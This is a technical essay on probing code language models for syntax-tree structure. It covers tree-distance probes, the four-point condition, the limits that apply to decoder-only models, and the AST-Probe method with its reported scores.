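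The distances between leaves still determine most of the tree. Biologists rely on this when they reconstruct evolutionary trees from living species, whose common ancestors are missing from the data, just as the inner nodes of a syntax tree are missing from the text.

The central result goes back to Buneman in 1971, and *Behind Every Great Tree is a Great (Phylogenetic) Network* (2017) gives a short statement of it. Take any four leaves, split them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and add up the distances within the pairs. For `a`, `+`, `b` and `c` in the flat tree, this gives:

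```
d(a, +) + d(b, c)  =  2 + 2  =  4
d(a, b) + d(+, c)  =  3 + 3  =  6
d(a, c) + d(+, b)  =  3 + 3  =  6
```

Distances between points come from a tree with positive edge lengths exactly when, for every four points, the two largest of the three pairing sums are equal. That tree is unique. The pairing with the smallest sum gives the grouping, which here puts `a` with `+` and `b` with `c`. Half the difference between the large and small sums, (6 − 4) / 2 = 1, is the length of the path between the two groups, which here is the edge between the sum node and the product node.

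Three leaves are enough to find the distance from each of them to the point where their paths meet. For `b`, `*` and `c` in the textbook tree, the distance from `b` to that point is:

```
( d(b, *) + d(b, c) − d(*, c) ) / 2  =  (4 + 5 − 3) / 2  =  3
```

The same calculation gives 1 for `*` and 2 for `c`, as the tree above confirms.

The three sums for `a`, `+`, `b` and `c` are 10, 12 and 12 in the textbook tree, and 3, 5 and 5 in the operator tree. Both trees give the same grouping as the flat tree, with a separating path of length 1. The three trees also give the same grouping for every other set of four tokens, although the order of their distances differs considerably. A score that compares groupings therefore depends less on the choice of grammar than one that compares distances.

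However, the distances do not capture the whole tree. They do not show which node is the root, so the flat tree's matrix does not place the sum above the product. A second probe for depth can help identify the root, as it does in English. The distances also omit labels, so `a + b`, `a - b` and `a < b` can all have the same matrix. A node above the whole program with a single child does not affect the distances either, because no path between two tokens passes through it.

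The matrix also contains far more distances than are needed to determine the tree. *Tracing evolutionary links between species* (2014) notes that 2n − 3 well-chosen distances are enough for a binary tree with n leaves. For 100 tokens, that is 197 of the 4,950 distances. The remaining distances should help a probe, since they may compensate for a few bad predictions. But predicted distances will almost never satisfy Buneman's condition exactly, so the tester also needs a rule for choosing the tree that fits them best.

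### From source code to a distance matrix

Tree-sitter produces concrete syntax trees, in which every pair of tokens has a distance. A compiler's AST omits many tokens, and tokens without a node have no distances. The tester can leave these tokens out of the distance matrix or add them back to the tree, as Casalnuovo and colleagues did for Java. Their method gives each restored token an extra node, so a semicolon would be one edge further from every other token than if it were attached directly to its statement.

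A concrete tree may also record differences that don't affect the program. `a + (b * c)` means the same as `a + b * c`, but tree-sitter grammars commonly have a separate node for a parenthesised expression. Adding this node to the flat tree raises the distance between `a` and `b` from 3 to 4. Punctuation also adds distances that are easy to predict, because the two parentheses around a list of arguments are two edges apart however long the list is.

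Hewitt and Manning ignored punctuation when scoring English, but doing so has a larger effect in code. Most tokens in Casalnuovo and colleagues' Java corpus were keywords, operators or punctuation, and leaving them all out would remove about 85% of the token pairs. One reasonable compromise is to compute distances in the concrete tree and score the probe twice, once on all tokens and once on only names and literal values. Both scores can use the same distances, because ignoring some leaves does not change the distances between the others.

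#### Chains of single children

Official language specifications can produce much longer chains than the textbook grammar. Tree-sitter's guide gives the example of `x + y` in JavaScript, whose specification encodes operator precedence in twenty levels of rules. Nine of these levels lie below the addition, so `x` and `y` are at least 18 edges apart, and most of the nodes between them have names unrelated to addition. Tree-sitter grammars can avoid this by hiding rules that only wrap a single child, which brings `x` and `y` within two edges of each other.

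Testers can also shorten chains after parsing. Utkin and colleagues' software can merge each chain of single-child nodes into one node. In the textbook tree, this reduces the distance between `a` and `b` from 8 to 5, and between `b` and `c` from 5 to 4. Removing the merged nodes as well gives 3 and 2, the distances in the flat tree. Removing nodes that encode only precedence is reasonable, since a model could predict code well without representing the specification's precedence levels. But some single-child nodes carry information, such as one that marks a function call as a complete statement.

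#### Long lists of statements

Tree-sitter's example grammar makes all the statements in a block children of a single node, so the first statement is 2 edges from both the second and the hundredth. A grammar that defines a list as a statement followed by a shorter list makes these distances 3 and 101 instead. Converting to binary trees, as *AST-Probe* (2022) does, must also break up long lists, which changes the distances too.

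Flat lists are difficult for a probe to represent exactly. A probe with 64 rows can place at most 65 points at equal distances from one another, so it will make errors on a block with more than 65 statements, whatever the model encodes.

Long lists also affect what the loss measures. Wan and colleagues trained their probe on code of up to 100 tokens. If a 100-token program has 20 statements of five tokens each, only 200 of its 4,950 token pairs lie within a single statement. The other 96% are pairs of tokens from different statements, and in a flat list their distances vary little. A probe could therefore get a low loss mainly by recognising which tokens belong to the same statement. Scoring pairs within statements separately would show whether it had done so.

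#### Several subwords, one code token

*TokenScope* (2026) notes that the subwords, or pieces of words, that a language model reads do not generally match the units of an AST. A model might split `exit_code` into `exit`, `_` and `code`, although the parser treats it as one token. Wan et al. and Anand et al. average the subword vectors, and Vigneaux et al. use a weighted average for English words.

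Anand and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can introduce small discrepancies. The algebra of squared distance shows where these come from. If h̄ is the average of a token's subword vectors hᵢ, and hⱼ is the vector of some other token, then:

```
average over i of ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
    =  ‖B(h̄ − hⱼ)‖²  +  average over i of ‖B(hᵢ − h̄)‖²
```

The last term measures how far apart the probe places the subwords of one token. Because it is never negative, the averaged vector is at least as close to the other token as the subwords are on average. A long name whose subwords are far apart can therefore seem closer to every other token, while the term is zero for an operator with a single subword. Training the probe on averaged vectors may compensate for some of this, but it is worth checking whether errors depend on the number of subwords.

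The reverse problem, where one model token covers several code tokens, is harder to fix. If a model's vocabulary has a single entry for `):`, the two code tokens share one hidden state. Any probe matrix B then puts them at distance 0, although two leaves of a syntax tree must be at least 2 apart. The tester has to exclude such pairs or tokenize the symbols separately, which gives the model unfamiliar input.

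### Edge count and syntactic closeness

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, object to using edge counts at all. They argue that two tokens separated by few edges are not necessarily closely related in syntax. They also doubt that distances in a model's high-dimensional space should match distances in a tree, and give an example for each point.

To illustrate the high-dimensional space, they use a function that compares `a` with `b` in an `if` condition and later returns `a`. In their tree, the `a` in the condition is two edges from `b` and four from the returned `a`. They measured the Euclidean distances between the hidden states of CodeBERT, a model of code, and found the reverse order, with 85.45 between `a` and `b` and 65.78 between the two occurrences of `a`.

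But these figures are raw distances, whereas a structural probe measures distance after a learned map. Two occurrences of the same name naturally have much in common, and B can discard the directions that encode the name. Suppose each hidden state contained just four numbers, with the name in the first and the token's place in the tree in the other three:

```
                         name     place in the tree

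a in the condition         0      1     0     0
b in the condition         9      0     1     0
a in the return            0      0     0     √3
```

The raw squared distances are 81 + 1 + 1 = 83 between `a` and `b`, and 1 + 3 = 4 between the two occurrences of `a`. If B discards the first number, these distances become 2 and 4, as in the tree. So the CodeBERT figures don't rule out a perfect structural probe, but only a trained probe tested on new programs can establish that CodeBERT contains directions that encode tree distances.

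Other evidence suggests that raw distances mostly reflect something other than syntax. Anand and colleagues plotted code models' hidden states in two dimensions without training on trees, and the tokens clustered by type instead of syntactic relation.

Anand and colleagues also question whether a linear map is enough. They clustered the differences between hidden states, hᵢ − hⱼ, with an algorithm that needs no trained classifier. If a model encodes a property linearly, they argue, the algorithm should need only one cluster for each value of the property. For pairs of a keyword and any other token, it needed between 9 and 13 clusters to cover the five tree distances from 2 to 6 in the last layers of eight models. For pairs of a keyword and a name, it needed exactly five clusters in four of the eight models.

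Extra clusters are not necessarily a problem for the structural probe, because it applies a linear map B to each difference and then squares the length. A difference at tree distance 2 should have a squared length of 2 after the map, but it can point in any direction. Along a single line, distance 2 could then correspond to both √2 and −√2, and distance 3 to both √3 and −√3. Any interval that contains both values for distance 3 also contains both values for distance 2, so one cluster per distance would not work even if the probe were perfect. The drop in accuracy at longer distances is more concerning. In GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, accuracy for keywords paired with any token fell from 0.84 at distance 2 to 0.57 at distance 6.

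Ma and colleagues' other example concerns the tree itself. In their drawing of a function, the parameter `b` is four edges from the parameter `c` and also four from the word `return`. They argue that `b` should be closer to `c`, since both are parameters. But the tie depends on how they drew the tree. Tree-sitter's example grammar leaves the details of parameters open. If each parameter has its own node for its type and name, the relevant part of the tree looks like this:

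```
function_definition
├─ parameter_list
│  ├─ parameter
│  │  └─ b
│  └─ parameter
│     └─ c
└─ block
   └─ return_statement
      └─ return
```

Here `b` is still four edges from `c`, but it is six from `return`, so the edge count agrees with Ma and colleagues' intuition.

Their general point still holds, because equal edge counts can stand for different relations. In the flat tree, `a` and `+` are two edges apart, and so are `b` and `c`, but the first pair is a variable and its operator, while the second is two variables. Edge counts can still be informative within the trees of a single parser. Anand and colleagues note that `if` is two edges from `var1` in `if var1:` and three in `if var1 == var2:`. In a Python function definition, `def` is two edges from the function's name, three from an ordinary parameter and four from one with a default value.

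The full set of distances determines how tokens are grouped, so a structural probe does not need every edge count to reflect how close two tokens are. The objection is stronger against studies that report only a distance correlation. A high correlation shows that the probe roughly reproduces the order of the distances in one parser's tree, but that tree may not match a programmer's idea of which tokens belong together.

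Ma and colleagues replace edge counts with a test of whether two nodes belong to the same subtree, where each subtree covers one syntactic expression. Code models do well on this test, but it doesn't measure how far apart two nodes are, and researchers still have to decide where each subtree begins and ends. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps edge counts and adds a test of whether two tokens share a parent. That can also depend on the grammar, since `b` and `c` share a parent in the flat tree but not in the textbook tree.

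## Training a distance probe on code models

Wan and colleagues applied the structural probe for English to code almost unchanged. They kept the single matrix B, the squared distances and the loss over all pairs of tokens, but took the trees from a parser instead of annotators. Their best layer reached a Spearman correlation of 0.86, about the same as BERT on the Penn Treebank. However, the probe reached 0.60 on vectors that contain no information about the surrounding code.

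### From sentences to functions

Wan and colleagues used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which have 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, like BERT-base. Both models were trained on CodeSearchNet, a large collection of GitHub functions in six programming languages, to predict masked tokens from the text on either side. CodeBERT's training text pairs code with natural-language descriptions. GraphCodeBERT also learns from data flow, a record of which variables get their values from which others. The Python, Java and PHP functions in the experiment came from CodeSearchNet too, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

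They trained a matrix B for each layer on code of up to 100 tokens. They call their trees ASTs, but keywords such as `for` and `in` are leaves, which makes them closer to concrete syntax trees. They scored the probe by Spearman correlation on lengths from 5 to 50, as Hewitt and Manning did. Fifty tokens make a long English sentence but a short function, so the score leaves out much of the code that programmers actually write. These are the results for Python:

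| Hidden states | Distance correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, before the first layer | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

Both models peaked at layer 5. The paper shows the Java and PHP results only in a graph. GraphCodeBERT leads at every layer in all three languages, and Wan and colleagues conclude that building syntax into a model's training helps. But a lead of 0.01 in Python, without an error estimate, is weak evidence, and their text gives CodeBERT's best score as 84% while their table gives 0.85. The lead recurs across layers and languages, so it may be real. Even if it is, GraphCodeBERT's extra training is on data flow, not the syntax tree.

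The early peak agrees with the results of Ma and colleagues, whose classifier was best at telling whether two nodes share a subtree when applied to layers 2 to 4 of such models. Wan and colleagues' analysis of attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, seems to point to deeper layers. In one part of CodeBERT's layer 11, 67% of the weights above 0.3 joined tokens with the same parent. However, Anand and colleagues showed that this threshold excludes more than 99.5% of weights. Those that remain often just link each token to the next. With a lower threshold, the match with syntax got worse in the deeper layers of models like CodeBERT.

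### What a starting point of 0.60 means

Before the first layer, the vector for `b` in `a + b * c` depends only on the token `b` and its position, but the probe still puts the distances in roughly the right order. Position helps because neighbouring tokens tend to be close in the tree, and in English a baseline based on word order alone reached 0.58. The tokens also help, because a probe can learn that `def` is usually close to a colon, or that a dot tends to lie deep in the tree.

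Depth alone can produce a surprisingly high correlation. The tree distance between two tokens is the sum of their depths below their lowest common ancestor, the deepest node that contains both. Take a program that consists of assignments like `x = a + b`, all in one block:

```
block                    depth below the block
├─ assignment
│  ├─ x                  2
│  ├─ =                  2
│  └─ sum
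│     ├─ a               3
│     ├─ +               3
│     └─ b               3
├─ assignment
│  └─ ...
```

For tokens in different assignments, the lowest common ancestor is the block. Two `=` signs are therefore 2 + 2 = 4 edges apart, and an `=` in one assignment is 2 + 3 = 5 edges from a `+` in another. A probe can get all these distances right without knowing which tokens belong together. It only has to place each token in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, at a squared length equal to its depth:

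```
‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²  =  ‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖²  =  depth(i) + depth(j)
```

The predictions are wrong only within an assignment, where `a` and `b`, for example, come out 6 apart instead of 2. The correlation, computed for each token and then averaged, rises with the length of the program:

| Assignments | Tokens | Correlation from depth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.81 |
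| 20 | 100 | 0.90 |

Real functions are less regular than this, and the vectors before the first layer contain only partial information about depth. An `=` or a `+` usually indicates its own depth, but a name could be on either side of the assignment. The table therefore does not predict CodeBERT's score, but it shows why a probe can reach a correlation of 0.60 without any information about grouping, and why the same correlation is weaker evidence of grouping on long programs than on short ones. Wan and colleagues scored short functions, where depth alone gives a low correlation, so their 0.85 probably reflects some information about which tokens belong together.

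*Refit the Probe* (2026) found an even higher score at the input layer for a related property, the number of brackets open at each token of a Python function. A probe on that layer predicted the number correctly for 85.9% of tokens in the small language model Pythia-160M and 81.6% in Mamba-130M. Most tokens are inside few brackets, so guessing a low number is usually right. The paper therefore compares how early each model approaches its best score and draws no conclusions from the scores themselves.

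Wan and colleagues' only baseline is a probe on the vectors before CodeBERT's first layer. They did not probe CodeBERT with random weights or test how well distance in the text predicts distance in the tree. The missing random-weight baseline matters more. In English, passing ELMo's word vectors through an untrained layer raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73, and a similar gain would take CodeBERT from 0.60 past 0.85. An untrained CodeBERT would probably gain less, because its vectors seem to contain position information before the first layer, while ELMo's word vectors do not. Still, without this baseline we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.60 to 0.85 comes from what CodeBERT learned.

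### A correlation is not a recovered tree

When distances are predicted from depth alone, all three of Buneman's pairing sums for any four tokens equal the total of the four depths. The predicted distances therefore describe a star, in which every token connects directly to one central node. On the program with 20 assignments, a probe could reach a correlation of 0.90 this way without recovering a single assignment.

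Exact distances between leaves determine how the leaves are grouped, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they object that Wan and colleagues' approach cannot recover the syntax tree at all. But Wan and colleagues never turned their predicted distances into trees, so they have no score comparable to the percentage of correct edges that Vigneaux and colleagues and others report for English.

They did build trees in another experiment, which trained no probe. It measures how much each pair of adjacent tokens differs, cuts the program where the difference is largest, and repeats this within each part. The difference can come from the hidden states or from the attention weights. These are the F1 scores for Python:

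| Source of the tree | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Random cuts | 16.9 |
| CodeBERT, before the first layer | 19.1 |
| Always cutting off the first token | 26.4 |
| CodeBERT | 45.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.3 |

Adding a preference for trees that branch to the right, as Python's usually do, raised the two models' scores to 50.2 and 54.8. Both models clearly beat the simple baselines, which is better evidence of grouping than the distance correlation. But the best trees came from attention weights, so the scores don't measure how well the trained probe's distances would do. The trees are also binary and unlabeled, a limitation that Hernández López and colleagues tried to remove in *AST-Probe*. The F1 score also identifies each inner node by only two of its tokens, which makes it hard to compare with scores from other studies.

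### Three OCaml trees

*Novice Type Error Diagnosis with Natural Language Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses a structural probe to explain why one model outperformed another. Geng and colleagues trained models on students' OCaml programs to find the tokens responsible for type errors, such as using a list where a number belongs. Their accuracy measure is the number of tokens that are both flagged and faulty, divided by the number that are either. When trained on programs from a 2014 course and tested on programs from 2015, BERT Large scored 59.7%, and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, scored 7.3%. They suspected that BERT encodes more of a program's structure.

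Geng and colleagues give three example trees as evidence, with no score over a test set. In the first, BERT's tree links `+` to `5`, and `*` to both `2` and `a`, while the LSTM's has only the link between `*` and `a`. In the second, BERT's tree links `+` to `y`, and in the third it links `+` to `x` and `y`. The LSTM's trees lack these links. They call the reconstructed trees "not adequate" but consider BERT's more meaningful.

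Three examples could not establish a general difference even if they were clearer. All the links that Geng and colleagues name join an operator to a single number or variable, and these normally sit next to each other in OCaml code. Linking every token to the next one would probably produce the same links without any model. BERT Large also has a different architecture from the LSTM and was pre-trained on a large amount of English, while the LSTM was not pre-trained, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. A smaller BERT without pre-training still scored 45.4% on the same test, and probing it would have been a fairer comparison. The OCaml study therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence that code models encode syntax trees.

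### A limit for models that read left to right

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT read the whole program before producing their final hidden states. Decoder-only models, the usual choice for generating code, do not. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) defines them as models that update each hidden state from past inputs. A token's hidden state therefore cannot depend on anything that comes after it, although its place in the tree often does:

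```
a + b * c              a + b - c

sum                    difference
├─ a                   ├─ sum
├─ +                   │  ├─ a
└─ product             │  ├─ +
   ├─ b                │  └─ b
   ├─ *                ├─ -
   └─ c                └─ c

a to b: 3 edges        a to b: 2 edges
```

Up to `b`, the two expressions are identical. A decoder-only model therefore gives `a` the same hidden state in both expressions, and the same is true of `b`. Whatever the matrix B, the probe predicts the same distance p in both cases, and its two errors add up to at least 1:

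```
|3 − p| + |2 − p|  ≥  1
```

A neural network in place of B would face the same limit, because it would receive the same input twice. Choosing another tree doesn't help either, because the distances are also 3 and 2 in the operator tree, and 8 and 7 under the textbook grammar once it includes subtraction.

If the same beginning occurs often, the best prediction of a distance depends on how the code usually continues. Suppose the distance turns out to be 2 in 70% of cases and 3 in the rest. The structural probe's loss uses absolute errors, so it is lowest when the probe always predicts 2, with an average error of 0.3. A model may do better when earlier code helps predict what comes next. Since code is so predictable, this limit on accuracy could be fairly mild in practice.

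Even in very common code, the distance between two tokens can depend on tokens that come after both of them. In a tree with a node for each call and each attribute, `x` and `f` are two edges apart in `x = f`, three in `x = f(y)` and four in `x = f.g(y)`. The same is true of the examples that Anand and colleagues give, where the comparison in `if var1 == var2:` and a parameter's default value both come after the tokens whose distance they change.

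Anand and colleagues treat low accuracy on such distances as a sign that a model does not encode the syntax. For CodeGen, the decoder-only model in their study, some errors are unavoidable whatever it encodes, but their results don't show how many. For keywords paired with any other token, CodeGen's accuracy averages 0.57 over the five distances, against 0.71 for GraphCodeBERT. For keywords paired with names, both average 0.61. The two models also differ in size and training data, so even the 0.14 gap may have little to do with reading direction.

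Bidirectional models such as CodeBERT can avoid the limit because, from the first layer onwards, the hidden state of `b` can depend on the token after it and so differ between `a + b * c` and `a + b - c`. Only the vectors before the first layer are still subject to the limit, which is one reason to expect the correlation to rise once the layers begin to mix in context.

A distance probe can fail to recover the syntax tree from a decoder-only model even if the model encodes it. In `a + b * c`, the hidden state at `c` could encode that `b` and `c` belong together, because the model has seen the whole expression by then. But the probe estimates the distance between `a` and `b` from their own two hidden states, which the model computes without seeing `c`. One remedy is to score only pairs whose distance is already settled when the later token appears. In `(a + b) * c`, for instance, nothing after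 the closing parenthesis can change the distance between that parenthesis and `a`. A tester could also give the model the program twice and probe the second copy, whose tokens come after a complete version of the program.

### Distance probes on decoder-only models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a tree-distance probe on a decoder-only code model. Such probes are common for English. Chen and Chin trained them on 13 language models, and Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to sentences whose structure differs in ways that dependency trees do not record. GPT-2 also processes English only from left to right, yet Vigneaux and colleagues' probe recovered 77.6% of edges from it, so this limit need not prevent the method from working.

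The closest work is *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which trained distance probes on decoder-only Qwen models, but used small binary trees rather than syntax trees. Each prompt described a tree with numbered nodes and asked the model for the shortest path between two of them. The researchers probed the hidden states of the node numbers in the answer. This avoids the left-to-right limit, because the model has read the entire tree before it writes its answer. The probe did better than one trained on shuffled trees, and it worked better when the model's answer was correct. Its correlation stayed high on trees deeper than those used in training.

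The probe was much less successful on ordinary mathematics problems, where another language model judged how the steps of a solution depend on one another. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the correlation on correctly solved problems was only 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Dawes and colleagues used ordinary distance instead of squared distance, which may have limited the probe's performance. Ordinary distance cannot exactly represent a node with three neighbours, and every binary tree with two full levels below the root has such nodes.

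Research on code models has gone in other directions:

- Yin et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, probed the decoder-only models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for the types of syntax-tree nodes. Accuracy dropped to its lowest point at layer 9 in the first model and layer 36 in the second, then recovered in later layers. A node's type does not determine its distance from other nodes.
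- Ma and colleagues included the decoder-only models StarCoder and CodeLlama in their subtree test. Both did well in early layers, around layers 4 and 5, and improved again in the last layer, but neither had a clear advantage over much smaller models.
- Wu and colleagues tested tree distances by clustering, without a trained probe. An existing code model, CodeSSM, did better than a comparable transformer before fine-tuning, but each of its layers processes the code in both directions.
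- Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *CoHalLo*, reconstructed syntax trees to locate errors in AI-generated code. They still used CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two other models from the same period.

Wan and colleagues' scores therefore remain the main evidence from distance probes on code, and they come from two bidirectional models with 12 layers each. The scores do not automatically apply to the decoder-only models that now generate code, because those models often compute a token's hidden state without access to the later tokens that determine the syntax tree.

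## Recovering the whole labelled tree with AST-Probe

A distance probe can't tell `a + b` from `a - b`, because tree distances carry no labels. Hernández López and colleagues designed AST-Probe to recover both the groups of tokens and the names of the constructs, so its output is a complete syntax tree with nodes such as `if_statement`. It uses only the gaps between neighbouring tokens, rather than the distance between every pair, because those gaps are enough to rebuild the tree.

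### From a syntax tree to a binary tree

Their running example is a Python loop with an `else` branch that contains two short statements:

```
selected = element
break
```

The syntax tree of this branch is on the left, and the binary tree that AST-Probe works with is on the right:

```
syntax tree                  binary tree

block                        block
├─ expression_statement      ├─ expression_statement-assignment
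│  └─ assignment             │  ├─ selected
│     ├─ selected            │  └─ ∅
│     ├─ =                   │     ├─ =
│     └─ element             │     └─ element
└─ break_statement           └─ break   (note: break_statement)
   └─ break
```

Hernández López and colleagues call the tree on the left an AST, but it keeps tokens such as `=` as leaves, so it is closer to a concrete syntax tree. In the binary tree every inner node has exactly two children. Getting there takes three changes:

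- `expression_statement` has only one child, `assignment`, so the two merge into a single node that keeps both names.
- `assignment` has three children. The first stays in place, and the other two move under a new node marked ∅, which does not stand for any construct.
- `break_statement` contains a single token. The node disappears, and its name becomes a note on the token.

All three changes are reversible, so the binary tree contains the same information as the original.

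### Three lists and the way back

The next step turns the binary tree into three lists. Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Straight to the Tree*, devised this encoding for parsing English and Chinese. For each gap between neighbouring tokens, find their lowest common ancestor. Its height, counted upwards from the leaves, goes into the list d, and its label goes into the list c:

| Gap | Height (d) | Label (c) |
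|---|---|---|
| `selected` and `=` | 2 | `expression_statement-assignment` |
| `=` and `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element` and `break` | 3 | `block` |

The third list, u, has one entry per token and holds the notes, which here gives (∅, ∅, ∅, `break_statement`).

Recovering the tree from the lists starts with cutting the program at the largest number in d = (2, 1, 3). The 3 separates `break` from the other three tokens, and its label marks the whole span as a `block`. The largest number in the left part is the 2, which separates `selected` from `= element`, and its label marks the three tokens as an `expression_statement-assignment`. The last cut, at the 1, separates `=` from `element` under a node marked ∅. Removing the ∅ node, splitting the merged name into two nodes and restoring `break_statement` above `break` gives the original tree.

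Only the ranking of the numbers matters, so (20, 5, 31) would produce the same tree. Shen and colleagues call any list with the right ranking the tree's syntactic distances. A program of 100 tokens has 99 syntactic distances, while a structural probe has to match 4,950 tree distances.

The encoding also removes much of the dependence on the grammar. For `a + b * c`, the distances in the flat tree and the textbook tree correlate at only 0.36. But merging the textbook tree's chains of single children gives both trees the same binary shape and the same list, d = (4, 3, 2, 1), so they differ only in their labels. Ma and colleagues also raise their objection to edge counts against AST-Probe, but it largely does not apply, because AST-Probe never predicts the number of edges between two tokens.

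Breaking up long lists has a cost, however. A block of four statements becomes a chain in which each node splits off one statement from the left:

```
block
├─ statement 1
└─ ∅
   ├─ statement 2
   └─ ∅
      ├─ statement 3
      └─ statement 4
```

The gap after the first statement must therefore rank above the gap after the second, and so on, and only the first gap has the label `block`. If a probe ranks the second gap highest, the label covers only the first two statements. The four statements have equal status in Python, and the ranking comes only from the way the encoding builds binary trees, so a model could represent the block well and still lose points here.

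### What the probe learns

AST-Probe has to predict the three lists from hidden states. It first reduces each hidden state hᵢ, which has 768 numbers in CodeBERT, to a point pᵢ with fewer, such as 128. It does so with a matrix V whose columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1:

```
pᵢ = Vᵀhᵢ

predicted d for the gap after token i   =  ‖pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ‖²
score of label l for the same gap       =  (vector for l) · (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)
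score of note m on token i              =  (vector for m) · pᵢ
```

V defines a 128-dimensional subspace of the hidden-state space, which Hernández López and colleagues call the syntactic subspace. In this subspace, the squared length of the vector from one token to the next gives the height of the gap between them. The gap's label is the one whose own vector has the largest dot product with that token-to-token vector.

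The projection has 768 × 128 = 98,304 parameters. Each possible label or note adds a vector of 128 numbers, so 200 labels and notes in total would bring the count to 123,904. A structural probe with a 768 × 768 matrix B has 589,824 parameters. Merged names such as `expression_statement-assignment` count as separate labels, and the probe cannot predict a combination that never occurred in its training programs.

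Training minimises the sum of four terms. The first compares the predicted heights d̂ for every two gaps i and j:

```
ranking loss = Σ over pairs i < j   max( 0,  1 − sign(dᵢ − dⱼ) · (d̂ᵢ − d̂ⱼ) )
```

A pair adds nothing to the loss if its predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart. For the four-token example, the predictions (2.5, 0.5, 3.0) are in the right order, but the first and third are only 0.5 apart, so the loss is 0.5. Swapping those two predictions raises the loss to 1.5. Shen and colleagues chose this loss because a squared error would penalize predictions that give the right tree but have the wrong values.

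The loss still penalises ordering mistakes that don't affect the tree. Once a cut has separated two statements, the order of the gaps inside the first relative to those inside the second makes no difference to the result.

The second and third terms are standard classification losses for the labels in c and the notes in u. The fourth is a penalty that keeps the columns of V perpendicular and of length 1:

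```
orthogonality penalty  ∝  ‖VᵀV − I‖²
```

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is meant to make V a true projection, which can discard directions of the hidden-state space but can't stretch or shrink the ones it keeps, as Hewitt and Manning's matrix B can. This difference matters for the claim about the size of the subspace.

### Reading from left to right

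Looking only at neighbouring tokens has an advantage that Hernández López and colleagues did not test. On a decoder-only model, a distance probe cannot get the distance between `a` and `b` right in both `a + b * c` and `a + b - c`. AST-Probe faces a similar constraint, because it must predict the same values for the first two gaps in both expressions. But it can still get both trees right:

```
                     a   +   b   *   c         a   +   b   -   c

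true heights           4   3   2   1             2   1   3   1
one possible output    2   1  0.5 0.2            2   1   3   1
```

The gap before the second operator decides the grouping, and by then the model has read that operator. A low value keeps `b` with `c`, and a high one splits the expression there. Some labels still depend on later tokens. In `a, b = c`, for example, nothing before the `=` shows that `a, b` is the target of an assignment. So the limit remains, but it should be milder than for a probe on all distances.

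### How one wrong cut affects the score

Hernández López and colleagues score a predicted tree by comparing its constructs with those in the parser's tree. A construct counts as correct if it has the right label and covers exactly the right tokens. Precision is the share of predicted constructs that are correct, recall is the share of true constructs that the probe recovers, and constituent F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

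Suppose the probe gets every label right in the four-token example but outputs the heights (3.0, 0.5, 2.5). The first cut now comes after `selected`, and the rebuilt tree is this:

```
expression_statement
└─ assignment
   ├─ selected
   └─ block
      ├─ =
      ├─ element
      └─ break_statement
         └─ break
```

Of the four constructs, only `break_statement` still covers the right tokens, so swapping two numbers lowers F1 from 1 to 0.25. The procedure does not check its output against Python's grammar, which does not allow a block inside an assignment. `break_statement` is also the easiest of the four to recover, since a probe can learn that `break` is always a `break_statement` without any information about the surrounding code.

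This test is stricter than the one Wan and colleagues used for their trees. Hernández López and colleagues object that the earlier method recovers at most binary trees without labels, and that it measures differences between complete hidden states even though syntax may occupy only part of them. They also object that its F1 score depends on chance, because Wan and colleagues sometimes pick at random one of the two leaves that identify a node. In their own illustration, they draw one node's leaf from three candidates. If they draw separately for the true and the predicted tree, two identical trees agree on that node only one time in three.

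These criticisms apply to the experiment in which Wan and colleagues built trees without training a probe, but not to their trained distance probe, whose matrix B can also discard the parts of a hidden state unrelated to syntax. The lack of labels is a limitation of both.

### The scores

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code snippets in each of three languages, Python, JavaScript and Go. They tested five trained models. Four of them had learned from code: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERTa and CodeT5. The fifth, RoBERTa, is a successor to BERT trained on English. None of the five is decoder-only. There were two baselines, CodeBERT's vectors before the first layer and a CodeBERT with random weights in its layers. These are the main results for Python:

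| Hidden states | Constituent F1 |
|---|---|
| The two baselines | 0.36 and 0.37 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 |

The best score in Go was 0.82. The Go and Python grammars divide programs into different constructs, some of which are easier to recover than others, so this score does not mean that the models represent Go better than Python.

CodeBERT scores twice as high as the baselines, so neither token identity nor the way untrained layers mix information can account for its result. This evidence is clearly stronger than that from distance probes, which lacked a comparison with random weights. The gap in scores also shows that the probe has not simply learned to parse, since it learned from the same 20,000 snippets in each case.

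GraphCodeBERT slightly outperformed CodeBERT in Wan and colleagues' experiment, but with AST-Probe the two models' scores on labelled Python trees are equal to two decimal places.

RoBERTa's score is the most surprising, because a model trained on English achieves about four fifths of CodeBERT's gain over the baselines (0.31 of 0.38). This may be partly because English text also contains brackets, lists and quotations, so a model has to keep track of what belongs together. Web text may also contain some code. The probe can then learn from its own training snippets which Python construct goes with which pattern. CodeBERT started from RoBERTa's weights, so much of what the probe finds in CodeBERT could predate its training on code, which adds only about 0.07 on these numbers.

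This makes it hard to interpret the 0.75 as a measure of how well CodeBERT has learned Python's grammar. An exact parser ensures that the reference tree is correct, but the probe may be picking up more general information about grouping that happens to fit that tree.

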